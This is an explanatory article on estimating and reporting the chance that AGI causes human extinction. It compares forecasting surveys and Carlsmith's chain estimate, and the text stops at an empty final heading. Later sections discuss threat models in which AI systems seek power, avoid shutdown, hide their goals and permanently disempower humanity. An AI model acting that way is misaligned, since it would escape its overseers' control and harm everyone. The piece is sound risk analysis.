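# Estimating the chance that AGI causes human extinction within fifty years, and how to report estimates close to zero

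## What is being estimated, and what does "close to zero" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have for years put numbers on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 brought this practice to the attention of millions. Some people give 10%, 20% or far higher. Others say "basically zero", which is harder to interpret. Suppose Marta and Joel both give that answer, but Marta means about 1 in 1,000 and Joel means 1 in 10 million, so their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

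Real sceptics differ by even more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Their opening answers, for a slightly broader outcome, ranged from 3% down to 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. The lowest figure may be a mistake, because one of the eleven later raised an answer that contained a typing error. By the end of the study, the lowest answer was one in a million. Ordinary language also hides differences between higher estimates. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of "I'm optimistic", which one person may use for a risk below 1% and another for a risk below 20%.

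### The belief and the event

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. People can have credences without a record of past cases. Someone watching a match can think team A has a 20% chance of winning, and bet accordingly, even if the two teams have never met. Credences about human extinction also lack such a record. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeats a remark that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure for an AI catastrophe is 10% to 20%, made to CNN, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". He may be right, but a guess is still a credence, and his remark is about how much to trust it. A near-zero credence is one below about 1 in 1,000, including exactly zero, so Marta's is at the upper edge of the range and Joel's is well inside it.

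Two people can compare credences only if they have the same event in mind, and "AGI causes human extinction within fifty years" leaves several things open, including what AGI means. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters worked on questions about global disasters. In a follow-up survey, FRI defined AGI as a scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI transforms the world to a comparable degree. Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about "powerful AI", which outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A person could expect powerful AI in this sense by 2040 and still doubt that machines will replace plumbers and nurses this century.

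The estimate also depends on whether it assumes that AGI arrives. The chance that AGI arrives and then causes extinction is smaller than the chance that it causes extinction once it is here. If Marta gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the period, her overall figure of 1 in 1,000 implies a 1 in 500 chance of extinction if it does arrive. The superforecasters in the XPT, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, more than quadrupled their extinction figure when FRI told them to assume AGI by 2070, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

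An estimate also depends on what counts as "caused" by AGI. Axios describes two broad paths to disaster: people turn a very capable AI into a weapon, or people lose control of it. A system beyond human control need not be hostile. One team of XPT forecasters imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without regard for the living things that need it. Some forecasters in the tournament thought that armed forces would build AI into their strategic planning without understanding it well, and that this would make nuclear war more likely. On a broad reading, extinction caused by AGI includes the system acting by itself, people using it to kill, and a war that it brings about. Someone who considers only the first of these is estimating part of the event and will tend to arrive at a lower number.

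Even on the broad reading, AGI must be involved. FRI's tournament question was about "artificial intelligence" of any kind. A nuclear war that began with a fault in a simple early-warning program could therefore count towards FRI's question, if it killed enough people, but not towards a question about AGI.

The estimate covers only extinction that happens between December 2026 and December 2076. If developers built an AGI in 2070 and it killed the last people in 2080, the estimate would not cover it. Most published figures have other end dates, such as 2050 or 2100, and need converting before they can be compared with a fifty-year estimate.

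### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. FRI set the threshold at a world population below 5,000, so its question did not require literal extinction, as Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) notes. The exact threshold affects the estimate somewhat. One XPT team estimated that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, so a disaster that only they survived would not count as extinction.

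The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all living people within five years, which at today's population is over 800 million deaths. Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. By his figures, the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), following the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the term to any outcome that ends in human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Such a decline could happen without anyone dying. For example, many writers would call it an existential catastrophe if AI systems took permanent control of the planet and kept eight billion people comfortable but powerless.

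Not all researchers use "existential catastrophe" this way. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a definition that a forecaster could in principle check, and counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which eight billion people lived comfortably but had no power would not count. Ezra Karger, who led the XPT, uses the term more loosely in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, counting both extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity as types of existential catastrophe.

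One person can consistently hold quite different probabilities for the three outcomes. Imagine a forecaster who pictures 10,000 equally likely courses for the next fifty years. In 300 of them AI systems take lasting control without mass death. In another 100, an engineered pandemic or a war that AGI brought about kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The survivors recover in 99 of those, and in the remaining one everybody dies. Her credences are then:

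- 1% for a global catastrophe (100 courses in 10,000);
- 3.01% for an existential catastrophe (the 300 takeovers and the one extinction);
- 0.01% for extinction.

Her estimate is close to zero for extinction but not for the other two. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied showed a milder version of the same pattern. Their median estimate was 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Some thought an AI might well kill a great many people but fail to reach those in remote places, or have no reason to try.

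The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and the term spread to the general public in 2023 after the release of the language model GPT-4. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and the term doesn't specify a date. The imaginary forecaster could therefore honestly give her p(doom) as 3% or 0.01%, depending on the outcome and period she had in mind.

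### Ways of writing a small probability

The same credence can be written as a percentage, as "1 in N", as odds or as a power of ten. Odds compare the chance that something doesn't happen with the chance that it does, so a 20% chance (1 in 5) is 4 to 1 against. For small probabilities, the odds are almost N to 1 against. In a negative power of ten, the exponent without its minus sign is the number of times 1 is divided by ten, so 10⁻³ is 1 in 1,000. Each further division by ten lowers the probability by one order of magnitude.

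| Percentage | 1 in N | Odds against | Power of ten | An event of about this frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | 10⁻¹ | Guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 10⁻² | Seven heads in a row with a fair coin (1 in 128) |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 10⁻³ | Ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024) |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | 10⁻⁴ | Guessing a random four-digit PIN at the first try |
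| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 to 1 | 10⁻⁵ | A straight flush in five cards from a shuffled pack (1 in 65,000) |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | 999,999 to 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Guessing a random six-digit login code at the first try |
| 0.00001% | 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 to 1 | 10⁻⁷ | One ticket matching all six numbers in a lottery that draws 6 from 49 (1 in 14 million) |
| 0.000001% | 1 in 100 million | 99,999,999 to 1 | 10⁻⁸ | One ticket winning the EuroMillions jackpot, 5 numbers from 50 and 2 from 12 (1 in 140 million) |

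The frequencies in the last column come from counting the possible results. They help readers picture the size of each number, but they are not evidence about which row extinction belongs in.

Percentages make the estimates at the lower end of this table look more alike than they are. On a scale from 0% to 100%, credences of 0.1% and 0.0001% both look like zero, and they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the first is 1,000 times the second. The same difference in percentage points separates 20% from 20.0999%, where the larger figure is only half a percent bigger than the smaller one. Given a million planets in Earth's situation, we would expect humans to go extinct on about a thousand of them if the chance were 0.1%, and on one if it were 0.0001%.

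By ratio, Marta's estimate is closer to those of people who worry about AI than to Joel's. Her 1 in 1,000 is a hundredth of a 10% estimate but ten thousand times Joel's figure. On the one-metre line, her estimate and Joel's would be at almost the same point, with the 10% estimate about ten centimetres away. Whether the difference or the ratio is more useful depends on what the estimate is for, but a reader who sees only percentages will hardly notice the ratio.

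### Three meanings of "zero"

Some people who answer "zero" mean that AGI cannot cause human extinction. They may think that nobody can build AGI, or that no intelligence, however great, could kill everyone. Taken literally, this is a credence of exactly 0, which is a strong claim because it has to rule out every path from AGI to extinction, including misuse and war. Often the speaker means something slightly weaker. The software engineer Grady Booch compared his own figure with the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move into a corner. Physics allows that, so the probability is above zero, but far below the bottom row of any table like the one above.

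Others mean that the risk is too small to bother with. The number behind that judgement depends on the speaker's threshold for concern. Marta may ignore anything under 1 in 500, while another person may start to worry at one in a million when everyone alive is at stake. People who give low estimates may still be concerned. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Comparisons can also leave the number unclear. Axios quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but a listener cannot turn that into a figure without knowing what probability he gives to nuclear war.

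The remaining meaning comes from the format of the questionnaire. If it accepts only whole percentages, anyone who rounds a credence below 0.5% to the nearest figure will enter 0. Marta, Joel and the person who thinks extinction impossible would therefore all give the same answer. With one decimal place, Marta could enter 0.1%, but Joel would still have to enter 0.0%. He would need five decimal places to record what he believes. An analyst who later opens the data cannot tell which zeros came from people who ruled extinction out and which were rounded down.

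## What figures do people give, and how small are the smallest?

Published figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 99.99% down to about one in 100 billion, and some people answer exactly zero. Many of the smallest come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. These estimates are old for this subject, since the forecasters stopped revising them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But no later study in this section shows in as much detail how far apart the low estimates are.

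### The 2022 tournament

About half of the XPT's 169 forecasters were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that FRI found the experts by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and by asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. It received about 500 applications, and research assistants decided which applicants counted as experts.

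From June to October, the forecasters wrote down estimates with their reasons, debated them in teams on an online platform, and revised them. They had 59 questions to cover. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought this spread the debate too thinly. He wanted to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

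Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so FRI used other incentives. It set aside money for accurate answers to questions that would resolve by 2030 and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and are scored on how accurate those predictions are. The headline figures for 2050 and 2100 are the forecasters' own estimates, for which they earned nothing directly.

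Hadshar gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by three dates:

| By the end of | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (29 people) | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | 1.1% (1 in 91) | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% (1 in 260) | 3% (1 in 33) | 8 |

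The ratio between the two groups' medians was largest for the near future, while the gap in percentage points was largest for 2100. Both groups' medians for 2030 and the superforecasters' median for 2050 are near-zero credences, but the other three medians are not. The superforecasters' median for 2100 is almost four times the 1 in 1,000 threshold, even though they have a reputation as the sceptical side of this debate. They also thought AI more likely to cause extinction by 2100 than nuclear war (0.074%) or all natural causes together (0.0043%). For 2030, however, they thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction.

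The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the XPT's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These numbers are sometimes mistakenly cited as the XPT's AI figures, as Karger himself did from memory in his interview.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. They find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. In favour of the second explanation, they point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates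 but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern of forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2060 should give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100, but the overestimate is harder to explain without bias.

According to a reader's comment under FRI's announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their estimates and he suspects that those who left would not have changed theirs much either.

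The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people), the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, just inside the near-zero range. Among the top fifth of AI experts (five people), it was 0.24%. These lower estimates may be weak evidence about the risk. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another, which helps them guess each other's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

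### What the medians hide

A median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, so it does not depend on how far below it the lower answers are. With 88 superforecasters, it is halfway between the 44th and 45th answers. The median for 2100 would have been 0.38% whether the 43 people below those two had all answered 1 in 1,000, like Marta, or 1 in 10 million, like Joel.

FRI published the raw answers. About half of the superforecasters' answers for 2100 clump together near zero on a scale from 0% to 100%, but spread out on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Leaving out the zeros, the highest answer is about 100 billion times the lowest. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the lowest must be about one in 100 billion or less. A single EuroMillions ticket is some 700 times more likely than that to win the jackpot.

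Several of the 88 superforecasters gave extremely low figures. The philosopher David Thorstad has put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, and that figure would not put him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

Seven participants, counting superforecasters and domain experts together, answered exactly zero. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. A plot of the data therefore has to leave the zeros out or put them at an arbitrary value, such as one in a quadrillion. Summary statistics that use logarithms have the same problem, and dropping the zeros to compute a standard deviation makes the group look more united than it was.

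The 29 AI experts were less divided about 2100 than about 2030. For 2100, two gave figures several orders of magnitude below everyone else's, and the other 27 were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, a range of about three orders of magnitude. The same experts' answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' answers, measured by ratio, were also further apart for 2030 than for 2100.

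It isn't obvious why people should disagree more about a period of eight years than about one of nearly eighty. Perhaps almost everyone thought extinction by 2030 extremely unlikely, but had to choose between one in ten thousand, one in a million and one in a billion with little experience of how those chances differ. If so, part of the spread comes from how people handle small numbers, and their views about AI play a lesser role. For instance, after FRI showed members of the public examples of rare events, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

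FRI's confidence intervals can make forecasters seem to agree more than they do. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. But the interval shows uncertainty about the median, and it can be narrow when many people give similar answers near the middle, however far apart the rest are. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, 0.38%, is a poor description of what most of them individually forecast.

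### Newer figures

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now collects forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked the panel about global catastrophe, with the usual threshold of 10% of humanity dying. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

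| AI causes a global catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The only near-zero figure here is for 2030 under slow progress. Experts with low and high estimates agreed that faster progress would increase the risk by giving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

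In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave median estimates for the same outcome of 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.73% and 2.13%. The experts' figures are close to LEAP's for rapid progress, and the superforecasters' are close to LEAP's for slow progress. This may be a coincidence, since the participants were different, but it fits McCluskey's guess that about half of the disagreement in 2022 was about how powerful AI would become this century. That can't explain all of the disagreement, because superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, compared with 6% for the AI experts.

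The XPT medians suggest that dividing the LEAP figures by a fixed number would not give reliable extinction estimates. The superforecasters' catastrophe figure was about six times their extinction figure for 2100, but a hundred times their extinction figure for 2030.

People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk at one summit gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not just AI, and an outcome much broader than extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction "fairly hard" and expected most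 of the risk to come from indirect effects, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because large answers pull it up, with one answer of 90% adding as much as 90 answers of 1%. Small answers have almost no effect on it, so changing one from 1% to one in a billion would lower the mean by less than 0.001 percentage points.

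This question had no end date. Another 655 researchers answered it for the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. A further 661 estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. This difference suggests that the researchers did not hold their numbers very firmly.

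The AI researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. So at least one respondent in twenty answered zero or a number that rounds to it.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | No end date | 5% |
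| 655 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | To 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, May to June 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, from AI | To 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, May to June 2026, rapid progress | The same | To 2100 | 10% |

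None of these rows is an estimate of extinction alone, so a near-zero credence in extinction is compatible with all of them.

For his own study, in November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general question from Grace and colleagues, word for word. He asked it five times at each reasoning setting and allowed any number of decimal places. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much.

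The number of models that agree adds no evidence for their figures, because the models did not reach them independently. Similar figures from 241 people who had worked separately might count for something. Developers train the models on overlapping text, which probably includes the published surveys on this question, and then shape their answers further during alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. The newer half of the models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 among the older half.

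The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, which doesn't look like simple copying. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk leaves open whether capable models have some insight into what AI can do, and notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability. The study offers little reason for someone whose own estimate is one in a million to change it. She already knew that the published surveys had medians of 5% or 10%, and the models may be repeating them.

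### The individual extremes

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one of the high figures of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation had set off that month's public debate, had warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In response, Hubinger agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was speaking of future systems, and GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models low.

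His figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas most of the survey figures include disempowerment and cover a century. Extinction within ten years is also extinction within fifty, so his estimate for the fifty-year question must be at least 10%. Some figures are higher, such as the 99.99% that Axios attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, but that one is for "doom" with no stated period.

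Yann LeCun is at the low end. Besides his comparison with nuclear war, he has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. The upper limit this implies for his estimate depends on the figure used for asteroids. A reader who puts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million will conclude that LeCun's estimate is below that. The limit is much looser if the reader instead uses the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from all natural causes by 2100, about 1 in 23,000. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes LeCun's view as "effectively zero".

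Hubinger gave only a minimum and LeCun only a maximum. If the asteroid figure is one in a million, Hubinger's minimum is 100,000 times LeCun's maximum. Both have spent their careers in AI research, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't explain the difference.

### Who answers, and who declines

Every figure so far comes from people who agreed to give one, and they may differ from those who did not. Karger describes the XPT's experts as a convenience sample of people interested in four months of forecasting. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated human extinction as a priority. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he met only a fraction of the participants.

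The reader who cited the dropout rates also pointed out, in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, that joining such a project is a more unusual choice for an expert than for a superforecaster. Superforecasters already enter tournaments in their spare time, whereas a university researcher who signs up to debate human extinction with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that extinction is possible. No one tested this on the XPT's participants, but it could explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates, even if neither group knows more about AI.

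The selection effect is even clearer among the 59 summit participants. The organisers invited leaders in work to prevent the danger, and people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose that career. The lowest answer, 5%, therefore reflects who was invited more than the range of informed opinion.

Grace and colleagues started from a better-defined population, everyone who had published at any of six venues in the previous year, but only 15% of those they contacted took part. If all the others had near-zero credences, the median for the whole population would be near zero, not 5%. That assumption is far-fetched, and the 15% may well be fairly typical, but it shows how much the missing answers could change the median. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This could be because thinking about the risk made them more concerned, or because people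 who were already concerned thought about it more.

The same doubt applies to Field's survey. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers, and found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. He takes this as a sign that unfamiliarity lowers people's estimates, but someone who finds the whole idea implausible also has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field asked respondents how far they agreed with various statements, not for a probability of extinction, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, which suggests that many sceptics will answer a survey that doesn't ask them for a number.

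Some sceptics avoid numbers on principle. LeCun says that any estimate would be a wild guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, think such forecasts are a mistake because the estimates have too little evidence behind them to act on. Someone with this view who gave a figure of "one in ten million" would be claiming a precision they think nobody can have. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a number, although he thought the chance of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of COVID was fairly high.

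Giving a very small number also invites the reply that nobody can be so sure, and readers on LessWrong were incredulous at Thorstad's figure. "Very unlikely" is easier to defend. People with high estimates also have reasons to be discreet. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but tone down their language in the press. Critics suspect that AI companies instead exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. The public record could therefore overstate or understate the high estimates, but at the low end its more likely fault is missing answers. For example, if Marta's estimate is 1 in 1,000 and Joel's is 1 in 10 million, but only Marta returns a questionnaire, the published median is 1 in 1,000. If Joel had also answered, the median would have been about 1 in 2,000, and the data would have included his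 figure.

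## How does multiplying several steps lead to a tiny number?

David Thorstad arrived at his figure of 1 in 5 million by multiplying six probabilities, four of which were 20% or higher. This is a chain estimate. The forecaster divides the route to a disaster into steps, estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. For three steps A, B and C:

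P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps follows a rule of probability, so it adds no error. The estimate can still be wrong if the forecaster misjudges the probability of a step, or if the disaster can happen without one of the steps.

The product of several probabilities shrinks quickly as steps are added. Six steps at 50% each give 1 in 64, six at 32% give about 1 in 1,000, and six at 10% give 1 in a million. A person can therefore reach an estimate near zero without giving any single step a probability that sounds extreme.

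### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a chain that many later forecasters have reused. He worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and his end date of 2070 was about fifty years away when he wrote. His subject was AI systems that escape human control and seek power for themselves. Each step assumes the ones before it:

1. Timelines (65%). By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.
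2. Incentives (80%). People have strong reasons to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to use.
4. High-impact failures (65%). Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%). The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
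6. Catastrophe (95%). This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Using his low-end figures for every step gives about 0.1%, and using his high-end figures gives about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the steps, but small increases in several of them can double the product. For example, multiplying 74%, 91%, 46%, 74%, 46% and 95% gives 10%.

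The chain ends in existential catastrophe, not extinction, so an extinction estimate needs one more step, the chance that everyone dies within the period if the catastrophe happens. If Marta accepted the 5% and gave this step 20%, her estimate for extinction by this route would be 1%. Carlsmith gives no figure for this extra step. He counts extinction as one way AI systems might remove humans from power, but thinks they could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

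### The same steps with other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. In the twelve public reviews, the overall probabilities range from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with those of Thorstad and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance.

| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Carlsmith's figure divided by Thorstad's |
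|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 0.1% | 400 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | about 230,000 |

Garfinkel's result is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, although their estimates for each step differ by less than a factor of three. He is somewhat more optimistic on five of the six steps, and the differences multiply. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called the argument reasonable and balanced, and found its claim that AI systems would tend to seek power the least convincing part. He also doubted that one system would do something as large as engineering, since thousands of people and many separate programs developed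 the International Space Station, and AI might divide such work in a similar way. He was more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking could arise only from the interaction of many parts. Carlsmith agreed, but thought that much of the useful thinking might still happen inside individual parts.

Thorstad's result, by contrast, is lower than Carlsmith's mostly because of two steps, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Together they lower it by a factor of 32,000, and the other four steps lower it by a factor of about seven. He gave higher figures than Carlsmith for two of those four, timelines and catastrophe. With Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment and his own for the rest, his result would be 0.7%, which is higher than Garfinkel's.

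His result also depends heavily on the number he uses to express strong doubt. Many people would call both 10% and 0.1% "unlikely", but if he had given alignment difficulty 10% instead of 0.1%, his answer would have been 100 times as high, or about 1 in 45,000.

By contrast, the arrival date of APS systems hardly affects a very small estimate. A reader in 2026 who now considers them certain by 2070 would raise Carlsmith's product to 7.9%, Garfinkel's to 1.4%, and Thorstad's from about 1 in 4.5 million to 1 in 3.4 million.

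### Thorstad's reasons

In his review, Thorstad asked for a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. He develops the first point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to many agents, but argues that this doesn't mean they will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

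Misalignment is also a matter of degree. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Researchers have documented systems that learned the wrong goal. For example, trainers rewarded one system for opening chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that broad training makes such mistakes less likely. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

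That exchange is some evidence that current models understand what people mean, but it is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system whose goal was to disempower humanity would have little reason to announce it.

Thorstad also examines mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Of all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour moving to where more options remain open as favour moving to where fewer do. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents should prefer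 Dreamland. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, we can learn little about what real agents will do by counting reward assignments.

These are serious objections to the 40% figure for alignment difficulty, but they don't by themselves justify 0.1%. Showing that an argument fails removes a reason to believe its conclusion. Putting the conclusion at one in a thousand also requires fairly strong reasons to think it false. The points about language models and broad training are reasons to think it false, but how far they support a figure as low as 0.1% is a matter of judgement.

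Thorstad's later work indirectly supports a lower figure for disempowerment. In a 2025 interview for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he explained why he had written against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. Without such a leap, people would have longer to notice and correct failures. But Carlsmith put less weight on a sudden leap than many writers did, and thought that systems might keep causing more serious failures even if progress were gradual. Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis may therefore lower the disempowerment figure and still end up far above 0.5%.

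### The superforecasters' version

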